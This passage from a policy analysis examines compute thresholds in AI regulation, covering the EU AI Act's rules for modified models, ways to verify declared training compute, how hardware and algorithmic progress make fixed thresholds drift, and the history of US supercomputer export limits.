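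The Commission chose a relative threshold because training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same amount of data. A fixed threshold would therefore have treated similar modifications differently.

If the modifier doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, it must use a third of 10^25 or a third of 10^23, depending on whether the original model poses systemic risk:

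| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the figure | Threshold if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, systemic risk | 1.3 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
| 9 × 10^24 FLOP, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

In the second case, secrecy about the original model lowers the modifier's threshold by a factor of 90. A small company that builds on other developers' models therefore has a good reason to choose one with a published compute figure.

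The new provider's documentation, copyright and data-summary duties cover only its own changes. But if the original model poses systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the new provider must notify the Commission and assess the risks. The Commission thinks few modifications are currently large enough for the rule to apply. The rule can also miss a series of smaller modifications. If three companies modified a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent of the original compute, none would pass the one-third threshold, although the final model would have used 1.9 times the original compute.

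### Checking a developer's declaration

A notification to the Commission must contain the estimated compute, to two significant figures, and a description of how the provider calculated it. The AI Act also requires providers to document training time and known or estimated energy use, and to show the Commission these documents on request. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that breach these duties up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

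An official who knows the number of chips, their utilisation, the number of active parameters and the number of tokens can repeat the comparison for Llama 3.1 405B. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a discrepancy of more than a factor of ten between the methods as evidence of non-compliance. Smaller discrepancies are hard to interpret. A developer that used 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP could declare 9 × 10^24 and still be within the usual factor of two. It could also halve both the chip-hours and the tokens in its report, and the two methods would give the same result. Detecting that kind of fraud requires information from someone other than the developer.

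**Cloud records.** A cloud company records a customer's chip-hours for billing and also knows how fast a network connected the chips. Using tens of thousands of chips on a fast network for several weeks suggests a large training run, and data traffic between the chips can help confirm it. Multiplying the chip-hours by the chips' peak speed and a plausible utilisation gives an upper limit on the customer's training compute.

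These records are less useful if the cloud company and the developer belong to the same group, since the group is then confirming its own figures. Another difficulty for the EU is that about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers could voluntarily ask their cloud companies for records as proof of compliance. The US remote-access rule has given cloud companies a separate reason to keep track of what some foreign customers rent.

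**Chip sales.** Sellers' records can show who owns enough chips for a large training run, including companies that have never declared one. Erben and colleagues propose that sellers report large transactions to the regulator. But sales records do not show what the buyer does with the chips, and they go out of date if the buyer resells them. They also omit chips that a company designs for its own data centres, such as many of Google's TPUs.

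Grid connections and building permits reveal large sites early, and electricity bills later give a rough check on chip-hours. At the 1.5 kilowatts per chip estimated for Colossus, the 16,384 chips that trained Llama 3.1 405B would have drawn about 25 megawatts and used about 46 gigawatt-hours in 78 days. But electricity use alone can't show that chips were training a model, because they could have used a similar amount answering users' questions.

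More detailed power data might help to distinguish training from inference. In training, thousands of chips start and stop together, and Meta reported sudden changes in power demand of tens of megawatts. Demand from inference for many unrelated users should vary more smoothly. An operator could hide the training pattern with batteries or by giving idle chips meaningless work, so its absence would not prove that nobody was training a model.

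Satellite images can reveal new buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, even in countries that do not cooperate. They work best for very large sites. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could reach 10^25 operations in about 290 days, but it needs only about 1.5 MW and could fit inside an ordinary data centre.

A regulator can estimate a model's training compute from its benchmark scores without the developer's help. The error is large, as the earlier example of Qwen-2.5 72B showed. A score that is unusually good for the declared compute is therefore a reason to ask questions, but it doesn't prove the declaration false, because an honest developer with an efficient training method would also score unusually well.

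Staff at a developer or cloud company may know about a hidden training run or a false figure, but a regulator can't count on them to report it. EU law protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for anonymous reports.

The table summarises what each source can establish:

| Source | What it can establish | What it cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
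| Developer's notice | Declared compute and the method behind it | Whether the inputs are true |
| Cloud records | Chip-hours a customer used, and probably whether it was training | Work on the customer's own chips or with other cloud companies |
| Chip sales | Who bought how many chips | Where the chips are now and what they do |
| Power and construction data | Approximate capacity and total energy use | Which model, if any, the owner trained |
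| Satellite images | Existence and approximate size of large sites | Chip types, users and most small clusters |
| Benchmark results | Whether the declared compute is plausible | The actual figure, except roughly |
| Employees | What happened inside a company | Anything, if nobody reports it |

Most of these sources reveal how much computing capacity a developer has more readily than how much it uses. According to Erben and colleagues, Meta announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. It trained Llama 3.1 405B on at most 16,384, in a cluster of about 24,000. An observer who assumed that Meta would use all 350,000 for one run of the same length would have overestimated the model's compute by a factor of 21. An observer who knows about only one site would underestimate the compute for a run that combines several.

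Capacity data can still help a regulator rule out owners with too few chips for a large training run. An owner with 100 H100s and no rented chips would need about eight years to reach 10^25 operations at 40 per cent utilisation, so a regulator can ignore it. An owner with 100,000 could reach that total in three days, and a regulator could only tell whether it had from records of use. The reporting rule that the United States proposed in 2024 would have covered both capacity and use, because owners of large clusters would have had to report on their training runs.

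Chips could eventually keep such records themselves. Under one proposal, they would log their activity for inspectors to read, and inspectors would use a register of chip sales to check that no chips were missing. According to Erben and colleagues, the technology did not exist in 2025, and a complete system would need governments, chip makers, cloud companies and developers around the world to cooperate.

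### What public datasets cover

Researchers outside government have to rely mostly on public sources. Pilz and colleagues compared the dataset of AI supercomputers they compiled for Epoch AI with estimates of chip production and sales, and estimated that it covered 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. It covered about 15 per cent of the largest companies' chips.

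The dataset's coverage was better for the machines that matter most for training thresholds, but it still included only about half of those used for the 25 largest known training runs. The main sources were company announcements, the TOP500 list and Epoch AI's database of notable models, so a company that announced nothing was likely to be missing. The dataset also left out any machine that, when it opened, had less than 1 per cent of the speed of the leading machine at the time.

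Pilz and colleagues found about 75 per cent of the recorded capacity in the United States and 15 per cent in China, and they believe their sample is broadly representative. But if the dataset covers 15 per cent of the world's capacity, the American share of the total could in theory be anywhere from 11 to 96 per cent, depending on where the missing machines are. The extremes are implausible, since other evidence also points to American dominance, but a modest bias in company announcements could shift the shares considerably.

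Epoch AI's later data on individual data centres is more detailed. With the error factor of 1.4 mentioned earlier, a site listed at 150 MW, the minimum for a large EU gigafactory, probably has between about 107 and 210 MW. That is accurate enough to identify the largest sites, but not to determine whether a site near a legal threshold has passed it. The range also doesn't account for sites that Epoch AI has missed.

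## What faster processors do to a fixed threshold

A fixed threshold's effect changes as chips improve, even when regulators can measure the threshold exactly. If a duty starts at 100,000 processors, the largest exempt site becomes more powerful with every generation of chips, so the rule gets looser. If the duty starts instead at a fixed speed or number of training operations, developers can reach the threshold with fewer chips and less money, so the rule gets stricter.

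### How fast each kind of threshold drifts

Rahman, in *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years*, puts the growth in 16-bit speed per chip at 36 per cent a year. Performance per watt has grown by about 40 per cent a year, according to Rahman's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, which predates Nvidia's Blackwell chips (the B200 and B300). Performance per dollar has grown fastest, at 49 per cent a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. If all three rates continued for five years, fixed thresholds would change as follows:

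| Fixed threshold | After five years | Effect on a duty |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 processors | A site at the threshold has 4.7 times the computing power | Looser |
| 150 MW | A site at the threshold has 5.4 times the computing power | Looser |
| $100 million of computing | The same money pays for 7.3 times as many operations | Looser |
| 10^20 FLOP/s | About 22,000 chips reach it instead of 101,000, at a seventh of the cost | Stricter |
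| 10^26 training operations | A run of this size costs a seventh as much | Stricter |

The consequences are reversed for a subsidy. A minimum in FLOP/s or H100-equivalents, like the one in the EU's tender, gets cheaper to meet, while a minimum number of processors gets more expensive because each new generation of chip costs more than the last. Epoch AI's figures imply about $13,000 for an A100, $26,000 for an H100 in 2025 and $42,000 for a B300, so 100,000 of each would cost $1.3 billion, $2.6 billion and $4.2 billion respectively.

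Legislators would find it hard to use these rates to adjust a threshold automatically. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range for annual growth in performance per dollar is 36 to 66 per cent, which compounds to a factor of 5 to 13 over five years. The growth was also uneven. Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Blackwell chips.

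Better chips are only part of the reason more sites and models pass a threshold. Pilz and colleagues found that the number of chips in the leading machines grew by about 60 per cent a year between 2019 and 2025, and the performance of each chip grew at the same rate. A duty that starts at 100,000 processors can therefore cover more companies every year, even though the sites it exempts become more powerful. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026).

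The AI Act allows for this kind of drift. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* points out that the Act requires the Commission to amend the training threshold when necessary, and that it gives "increased hardware efficiency" as one possible reason.

### 100,000 chips of each generation

The next table uses Nvidia's published speeds, without sparsity, for a site with 100,000 chips and an assumed 40 per cent utilisation. The speeds for Rubin, the newest Nvidia chip on the EU tender's list, are those Nvidia announced before launch.

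| Chip | Year | 16-bit speed of the site (FLOP/s) | Days to 10^26 in 16-bit arithmetic | Days to 10^26 in 8-bit arithmetic | Power of the chips alone (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^19 | 93 | Not available | 40 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^19 | 29 | 15 | 70 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.3 × 10^20 | 13 | 6 | 100 |
| B300 | 2025 | 2.5 × 10^20 | 12 | 6 | 140 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 × 10^20 | 7 | 2 | 180 to 230 |

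A company that stayed just below 100,000 processors and replaced its A100s with Rubins would have about 13 times as much 16-bit speed, but its legal status would not change. If the threshold were instead 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, the company would be far below it with A100s, just below it with H100s and well above it with anything newer.

The power figures are the chips' rated maximums, and the range for Rubin reflects press reports of two versions. Servers, networks and cooling add a lot to these figures, and at Colossus they roughly doubled the total, to about 150 MW per 100,000 chips.

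The gain in performance per watt depends heavily on the number format. In 16-bit arithmetic, an H100 performs about 1.4 trillion FLOP/s per watt, a B200 about 2.3 trillion and a B300 about 1.8 trillion. Rubin, at 1.7 to 2.2 trillion, is no better than the B200. Rubin is more efficient in 8-bit arithmetic, at 7.6 trillion FLOP/s per watt or more, compared with 4.5 trillion for the B200. A forecast of 40 per cent annual gains would have been much too high for a developer that still trained in 16-bit arithmetic.

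### Faster ratings from shorter numbers

Rubin is 1.6 times as fast as the B300 in 16-bit arithmetic and 3.5 times as fast in 8-bit arithmetic. The speedup for training depends on how much of the work can be done in 8-bit arithmetic. DeepSeek, for example, did most of the multiplications for its V3 model in 8-bit arithmetic but kept several sensitive parts of the calculation in longer formats.

Suppose a developer trains on Rubins in 16-bit arithmetic and can move 80 per cent of the work, measured by time, to 8-bit arithmetic, which is 4.4 times as fast. The remaining 20 per cent takes as long as before, so the whole run takes 38 per cent of the original time, making it only 2.6 times as fast. Memory and networks can reduce the gain further, because chips that finish their arithmetic sooner spend more of their time waiting for data.

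Shorter formats also account for part of the improvement in performance per dollar, because Epoch AI measures performance by TPP. By that measure, a B300 gives 2.33 times as much performance per dollar as an H100 at its 2025 price. The B300's unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic contributes a factor of 1.5. Without that factor, the ratio is about 1.55, which is more relevant to a company that trains in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic. B300s made up more than half of the spending that Epoch AI tracked in the last quarter of 2025, so excluding the factor lowers the average for all chips bought in that quarter from 2.3 to 1.9 times the H100's performance per dollar.

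A threshold in total operations gets stricter when developers switch to shorter numbers, even if they keep the same chips. The AI Act counts every operation equally, so a developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic and trains for the same length of time doubles its official total. The model would probably be more capable if the extra operations were used to train on more data, but not if they were used to repeat work because of rounding errors.

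Rated speed can also understate progress. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A threshold based on rated speed would have missed much of the growth in agent capacity.

### The American limits on supercomputers

The United States has already tried to keep a fixed performance limit up to date. From 1991 to 2006 it used a measure called composite theoretical performance to control exports of powerful computers, mainly to keep them out of foreign weapons programmes. The unit was millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS).

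Bureau of Export Administration's *Computers* (1994) sets out the formula. (The Bureau of Export Administration became the Bureau of Industry and Security in 2002.) An exporter first worked out how many million operations each processor could perform per second, then adjusted the result for the length of the numbers:

rating of one processor = operations per second × (1/3 + number of bits ÷ 96)

A processor that performed 1,000 million 64-bit operations per second had a rating of 1,000 MTOPS. One that performed 32-bit operations at the same speed had a rating of 667. Operations on shorter numbers counted for less, as they do under TPP, but the reduction was smaller. A 16-bit operation counted for half as much as a 64-bit one, compared with a quarter under TPP.

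The exporter then added up the processors in the machine, with a discount for all but the fastest:

rating of the machine = rating of processor 1 + C × rating of processor 2 + C × rating of processor 3, and so on

For processors with separate memories, C was at most 0.75 for the first 32 and fell in steps to 0.30 beyond the 256th. It was usually lower if the link between processors carried less than 20 megabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 exchanges data 30,000 times as fast as that, so the formula's standard for a fast link is as outdated as any of the limits. Ordinary computers on a local network did not count as one machine, so a hundred computers rated at 2,000 MTOPS each were still rated at 2,000.

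### From 195 to 190,000

*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006) traces most of the changes to the limit. From 1996, exports to "tier 3" countries, including China, Russia, India, Israel and Pakistan, had separate limits for military and civilian buyers.

| Announced | Limit (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer |
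| February 1994 | 1,500 | Definition of a supercomputer |
| January 1996 | 2,000 military, 7,000 civilian | Licences for tier 3 countries |
| July 1999 | 6,500 military, 12,300 civilian | Licences for tier 3 countries |
| February 2000 | 12,500 military, 20,000 civilian | Licences for tier 3 countries |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | Licences for tier 3 countries |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | Licences for tier 3 countries |
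| January 2002 | 190,000 | Licences for tier 3 countries |

The limit rose almost a thousandfold in about ten years. Ordinary computers were improving quickly too. In late 1997, the Bureau of Export Administration told Congress that many if not most personal computers were already above 195 MTOPS, the definition of a supercomputer only five years earlier. It expected laptops to reach 2,000 MTOPS within a year and thought video games might soon follow.

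Part of the increase came from using a reference machine with more processors. Officials chose 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000 because they expected eight-processor computers rated at 26,000 to be widely available by early 2001. Chips rated at 6,100 were due that autumn. Less than a year and a half later, officials chose 190,000 because of servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, each rated at about 6,500, which was hardly faster than the chips due in autumn 2000. A limit that officials tie to "widely available" computers therefore depends heavily on which computers they have in mind.

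### What Congress required

Congress was uneasy about the increases, and in November 1997 it passed a defence law requiring exporters to notify the government before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If the Commerce, Defense, Energy or State Department objected within ten days, the exporter needed a licence. The government also had to check on the computers after delivery. By early 2002 it had a backlog of about 700 checks in China, whose government decided when American inspectors could visit.

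The President could raise the notification level only by sending Congress a report on whether foreign companies sold similar computers, what military uses the computers had, and how those uses would affect national security. New levels took effect six months after the report, until Congress shortened the wait in October 2000. Because of the delay, for example, a company could sell a 20,000-MTOPS computer to China without a licence from August 2000 to February 2001 but still had to notify the government.

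The wait gave Congress time to object, but it also meant that each new level was out of date when it took effect. The Bureau of Export Administration said in 1997 that chips were doubling in performance every 18 months, which is an improvement of about a quarter in six months. If the original level had never been raised, most new desktop computers would have exceeded it by 2004, when McLoughlin and Fergusson report they were rated between 6,000 and 12,000 MTOPS, three to six times the notification level of 1997.

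### Clusters and the auditors' criticism

In *Export Controls* (2000), the General Accounting Office (GAO, now the Government Accountability Office), which audits the government for Congress, judged the system "ineffective". It could restrict a single powerful machine, but it could not stop a buyer from linking many weaker ones. People had already used readily available parts to build clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit of 28,000. One of the clusters pictured in the report was at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country.

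Officials at Los Alamos National Laboratory told GAO that such clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems and move the data by hand. An October 2001 Defense Department study found that clusters did not match the overall performance of machines from American suppliers. The State Department replied that clusters could do the vast majority of the same work.

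The measure was also out of date. MTOPS depended mostly on a processor's clock rate and ignored the time needed to fetch data from memory. Government, industry and academic experts had found in 1997 that machines' real performance differed from their ratings by up to a factor of two.

When President Bush raised the limit to 190,000 MTOPS, the auditors also objected. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) found that only one of the ten companies the administration named, Unisys, was making the 32-processor Itanium servers that were supposed to justify the change. The Commerce Department had relied on what the industry told it instead of doing its own study. There was also little evidence of lost business. In 2001 exporters applied for only 16 licences for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS, and the department approved all but one.

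GAO also thought the administration had neglected military uses. Computers at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 per cent of the Defense Department's computing needs. Energy Department specialists had concluded that machines with an effective performance of only 10,000 MTOPS would significantly help China's nuclear weapons designers.

The Commerce Department responded by quoting GAO's earlier finding that limits on individual machines could not prevent buyers from clustering them. GAO replied that clusters were slower and harder to operate, and that a higher limit would let foreign buyers avoid these problems. Both positions are reasonable, because a control can make a capability harder to obtain without denying it entirely, but nobody had measured how much the delay was worth.

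### The new measure of 2006

In April 2006 the government replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", under Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006):

adjusted peak performance = 64-bit floating-point speed × 0.9 for vector processors or 0.3 for all others

The new limit was 0.75 weighted teraflops (WT). Vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers, got a higher weight because they achieved a larger share of their peak speed on the relevant scientific work. The government wanted to focus the restrictions on specialised supercomputers and exempt machines built from ordinary parts.

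*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) gives two very different ratings for the same number of processors. A Cray XT3 with 4,096 AMD processors on a special network had a rating of 6.39 WT, more than eight times the limit. The same 4,096 processors in four-processor servers on an Ethernet network had a rating of 0.006 WT, because the rule counted only the fastest server in a cluster.

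GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that officials could not document why they had chosen 0.75 WT over other limits. Of 29 computers that had needed licences with extensive conditions since 2002, 28 would no longer need one. The Defense Department replied that computers lasted only three to six years, so many of the exported ones were already becoming obsolete. GAO pointed out that a machine the US government no longer wants may still be useful to another country's military.

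The new measure works poorly for AI chips. Nvidia's H100 has a 64-bit peak of 67 trillion FLOP/s, so one chip is rated at about 20 WT, 27 times the 2006 limit. The newer B300 has few 64-bit circuits and is rated at only about 0.4 WT. Under the 2006 supercomputer limit, the H100 would have needed an export licence and the B300 would not, even though the B300 is the stronger AI chip. The government has raised the limit several times since 2006.

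Another supercomputer limit, from 2022, has a similar problem. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. gov't tightens China restrictions on supercomputer component sales* reports that the United States banned sales of processors for Chinese machines that exceed 100 petaflop/s (10^17 FLOP/s) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 in 32-bit arithmetic, within 41,600 cubic feet. About 5,100 A100s, 1,500 H100s, or 77,000 B300s reach the 64-bit limit. That limit became stricter with the H100, then much looser with the B300 because Nvidia gave 64-bit arithmetic lower priority, although the 32-bit limit still covers much smaller B300 clusters.

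### What officials and industry concluded

Officials in the Clinton and Bush administrations came to doubt that they could control ordinary computing hardware. "We cannot control the uncontrollable", the Bureau of Export Administration told Congress in 1997. It argued that below 7,000 MTOPS a computer's speed made little difference to weapons design, and that a limit low enough to matter would cover computers from the corner store. By January 2001 the Clinton administration wanted to remove most controls on computer hardware, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Revises Computer Export Control Regulations*. The State Department under President Bush largely agreed.

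The computer industry agreed. CCIA, a trade association, called the system "badly broken". Companies argued that sales abroad paid for the research that kept American technology ahead, and that foreign competitors would take any business they had to refuse. There was little evidence for the second claim. GAO's *Export Controls*, testimony on a 1998 study, reported that manufacturers knew of no sales lost to foreign competitors in tier 3 countries.

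Outside experts mostly wanted to abandon MTOPS but disagreed about what should replace it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington, argued that no measure of hardware would work and recommended ending the controls. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, thought controls on software were more reliable. Supporters of MTOPS replied that an imperfect common measure was better than none.

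Congress kept its requirements, and in May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing them. The Commerce Department said it needed a change in the law to use any other measure, because the 1997 law named MTOPS. Specialists at Stanford University had already called MTOPS a poor basis for controls in 1995, but it was not replaced until 2006.

### How far the comparison holds

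Officials still set export limits with particular products in mind. They chose the old limit of 190,000 MTOPS to allow a particular server, and in January 2026 they set the TPP limit for case-by-case review just high enough for AMD's MI325X. Limits on single chips can also still cover consumer products such as Nvidia's RTX 4090, as the limits of the 1990s came to cover personal computers.

Current rules handle clusters better than the 2006 formula, because regulators can add up the TPP of all the chips in an order or a data centre. The 2006 formula would give Colossus, which links its servers by Ethernet, the same rating as one of those servers.

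The number of suppliers also differs, though less than it first appears. Few foreign companies could sell a complete supercomputer in the 1990s either, but the controls failed because buyers could assemble one from mass-market parts made in many countries. AI chips have no such open market yet. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia's chips accounted for about $48 billion of the $60 billion of spending that Epoch AI tracked, and most of the rest went to other American designers. China makes its own AI chips, however, and has built a very large machine, LineShine, without GPUs. If Chinese manufacturers caught up in quality and quantity, the old argument about foreign availability would apply again.

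Thresholds on whole sites differ from the old MTOPS limits most in how much they cost to reach. In August 2000, a university department could afford the roughly ten top mass-market processors needed to match the 28,000-MTOPS limit, even with the formula's discount for linked processors. Reaching 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic today takes 40,000 B300s, which cost about $1.7 billion without servers or a building. If chips continue to improve by 36 per cent a year, a single chip will reach that speed in about 34 years, whereas personal computers overtook the 195-MTOPS limit in five years.

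Much lower thresholds could go out of date as quickly as the old ones did. The November 2026 limit on remote access, 12 million TPP, equals about 758 H100s, which cost roughly $20 million. Based on the Rubin's announced training speed, the same limit equals only about 86 Rubins, slightly more than one rack.

The comparison also depends on what a government wants to prevent. Much of the weapons work that worried Congress in the 1990s needed far less computing power than the limits allowed. Engineers designed the F-22 fighter, for example, on a Cray supercomputer rated at 958 MTOPS. Training a leading AI model, by contrast, requires an enormous cluster, so a high threshold can identify the companies able to do it. Running a finished model is closer to the 1990s case, because a buyer can do harm with far fewer chips. A rack of the newest chips also does the work of several older racks.

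## Revising a threshold as training methods improve

Faster chips make 10^26 operations cheaper, while better training methods produce a more capable model from the same number of operations. A developer with better data or a better model design can also reach the same capability with less compute, so models just below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, although part of it comes from better data.

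Suppose the compute needed for a fixed capability halves every year. A capability that takes 10^26 operations at the start takes 5 × 10^25 after one year and about 3 × 10^24 after five, which is below both the EU's and California's thresholds. If chips also keep improving by 49 per cent a year in performance per dollar, the computing cost falls from about $70 million to about $300,000 over the five years.

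### How fast the required compute falls

Most measurements suggest a faster decline than this. A team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI published an early standard estimate in 2024. Using data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023, the team found that the compute needed to reach a given performance halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction per year.

In late 2025 Ho and colleagues made a new estimate with their combined scale of capability. They assumed that capability depends on compute and on the quality of the training method:

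capability = k × log(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the method. They measured k within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each generation share a training method and differ mainly in scale, and found an average of 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about six. This estimate depends heavily on k. Using k from the Llama 2 models alone gives a fourfold reduction, using k from the Llama 3.1 models gives a twentyfold one, and the full range is 1 to 50.

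In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Ho's personal best guess is a tenfold reduction each year when all stages of training are included, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. Tadepalli (2026) combines four estimates in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* and gets about 2.5, with a range of roughly 1.5 to 7.5. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

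The highest recent estimate is in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also drafted the treaty described earlier. For each level of capability, the analysis measures how quickly the smallest amount of compute used to reach that level fell, then averages the results with subjective weights. In the comments, the author concedes that a few outliers affect the average and that many proprietary models are missing because there are no compute estimates for them, but expects their absence to make the estimate too low.

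| Yearly reduction in compute | Needed after five years, starting from 10^26 | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold (the example) | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 years |
| 2.5-fold (Tadepalli) | 10^24 | 2.5 years |
| 6-fold (Ho and colleagues) | 1.3 × 10^22 | 1.3 years |
| 10-fold (Epoch AI) | 10^21 | 1 year |
| 60-fold (MIRI) | 1.3 × 10^17 | 7 months |

The five-year figures for the faster rates are hard to believe. At 60-fold a year, after five years a single H100 could do in about five minutes what now takes 100,000 of them a month. Ho is uneasy even about 10-fold, which would mean that methods improved a millionfold in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, two models with fairly similar designs. The high rates probably hold only for a short time after a capability first appears, while others are catching up.

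### Whether small models gain as much as large ones

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) dispute that a single yearly rate makes sense. They trained small language models with and without the main innovations of the past decade. Most of the innovations helped little, and all of them together reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten.

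The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, was the large exception, and its advantage grew with scale. An older design, the LSTM, needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. The switch to transformers and a later correction to the balance between model size and data account for 88 per cent of the gains the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

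If they are right, much of the measured progress comes from old inventions that help more as training runs grow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme version, in which better algorithms don't help a developer until it has enough compute to use them. A threshold would then become outdated more slowly than the table suggests, because small developers would struggle to reproduce what large ones had done.

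However, the experiments used at most 10^18 operations, and the researchers extrapolated from them to 10^23, still a hundredth of the EU's threshold. The experiments also left out most of the gains from better data. Data on real models suggest that small models soon match larger ones. Mertens and colleagues tracked the smallest model from a major developer that scored at least 15 per cent on MMLU-Pro, after correcting for guesses. The compute needed to train it fell 50-fold in about two years, and about 8,000-fold when they included smaller developers. A regulator that wants to know when models below a threshold will gain a dangerous capability should pay more attention to these small models than to the average model, while allowing for developers who train specifically for the benchmark.

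### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. According to Epoch AI, an early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of the larger model's training compute. If a developer matched those percentages with a larger model trained using 10^26 operations, the smaller model would need only 3 × 10^24.

Nobody has published a good estimate of how much distillation adds to progress each year among leading models. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models because part of a distilled model's capability comes from the compute used to train its parent model. They still found rapid progress, so distillation can't be the only explanation.

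Under the Commission's guidelines, the parent's training compute doesn't count towards the copy's total. When one company trains both models, a law that covers the whole company can close this gap. The gap is harder to close when an outsider collects answers from a regulated model over the internet and uses them to train an unregulated one. Lowering the threshold would help little, because a threshold low enough to cover the copy would also cover every ordinary model of the same size.

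### Reinforcement learning after the main training run

DeepSeek used about 20 per cent of its R1 model's compute for later training to improve reasoning, according to Erben and colleagues. That brings R1's total to roughly 4 × 10^24 operations, less than half of the EU's threshold, although the model performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1. An operation used for reinforcement learning can evidently improve reasoning more than one used in the main training run.

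There isn't enough public data to estimate a yearly rate for this stage. The best indirect evidence comes from Ho and colleagues, who found that the leading models began to improve 1.95 times as fast around April 2024. This evidence of a sudden acceleration is suggestive at best, since their method also detected accelerations in 38 per cent of simulated histories that contained none. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Heim and Koessler cite an older estimate that improvements made after the main training run had the same effect as using 5 to 20 times the original training compute.

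Erben and colleagues describe how this could make a compute threshold useless. Developers would stop training larger base models and keep improving the same one with later training that uses little compute, so its capability would rise while the official compute total barely changed. A threshold low enough to catch these improvements would also cover a great many other models. In 2025 the researchers saw no sign that this was happening.

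### More inference compute per answer

A training threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses for each answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that extra inference compute can improve a model's capabilities after training. Someone willing to pay $1,000 for an answer may therefore get a model to do things it can't do for its ordinary users.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) measured how fast the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell for models with public parameters, then divided by the fall in hardware prices. It estimated that inference became three times as efficient each year. Tadepalli gives a 90 per cent range of about 1.5 to 6.8 for one test of graduate-level science, and warns that the estimate depends on few models over a short period.

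If hardware also improves by a factor of 1.3 a year, as in the same research, a $1,000 answer would cost about $17 after three years. A regulator who tests a model only at today's normal budget could miss abilities that many people will soon be able to afford. Testing with a much larger budget would address this better than changing the threshold.

### The leading models keep growing

Supporters of compute thresholds reply that developers put much of what they save into larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, the training compute of leading language models was growing fivefold a year in November 2026. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively estimates that better hardware, higher spending and better algorithms together are equivalent to a tenfold yearly increase in compute. Mertens and colleagues calculate that growth in compute alone can account for all of the improvement in the best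 MMLU-Pro score in their data. If that continues, a threshold that rises with the largest runs can keep identifying the leading models.

A rising threshold stops covering older capabilities sooner than a fixed one does. Suppose a dangerous capability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, when the threshold is 10^25, and the compute required for it falls 2.5-fold a year. If the threshold stays at 10^25, developers need two and a half years to reproduce the capability below it. If the threshold rises fivefold a year, they need only about 11 months, which is all the time governments would have to prepare defences.

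The largest models are also not always the most capable. On Ho and colleagues' scale, OpenAI's small reasoning model o4-mini scored 2.47, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 scored 2.26. Claude Opus 4 was one of the two models that Epoch AI had estimated, by mid-2025, at more than 10^26 operations. Ho also wrote in 2026 that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. That is hard to reconcile with a fivefold yearly increase, and too few developers publish their compute totals to determine which is correct.

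### Ways to revise a threshold

Legislators can let officials change the number, add exceptions to it or tie it to something that moves by itself.

| Method | Who decides | How fast | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amending the number (EU) | The Commission, subject to objection | Months, with no fixed schedule | Trends in algorithms and hardware | Officials can put it off |
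| Designating a model (EU) | The Commission | One model at a time | Capabilities, users and other criteria | Somebody must notice the model |
| Scheduled review (California) | A state department advises, the legislature decides | Yearly advice, then a new law | Recent evidence and standards | The legislature can ignore the advice |
| Relative threshold | A formula | At once | Compute of the largest runs | Sudden jumps and secrecy |
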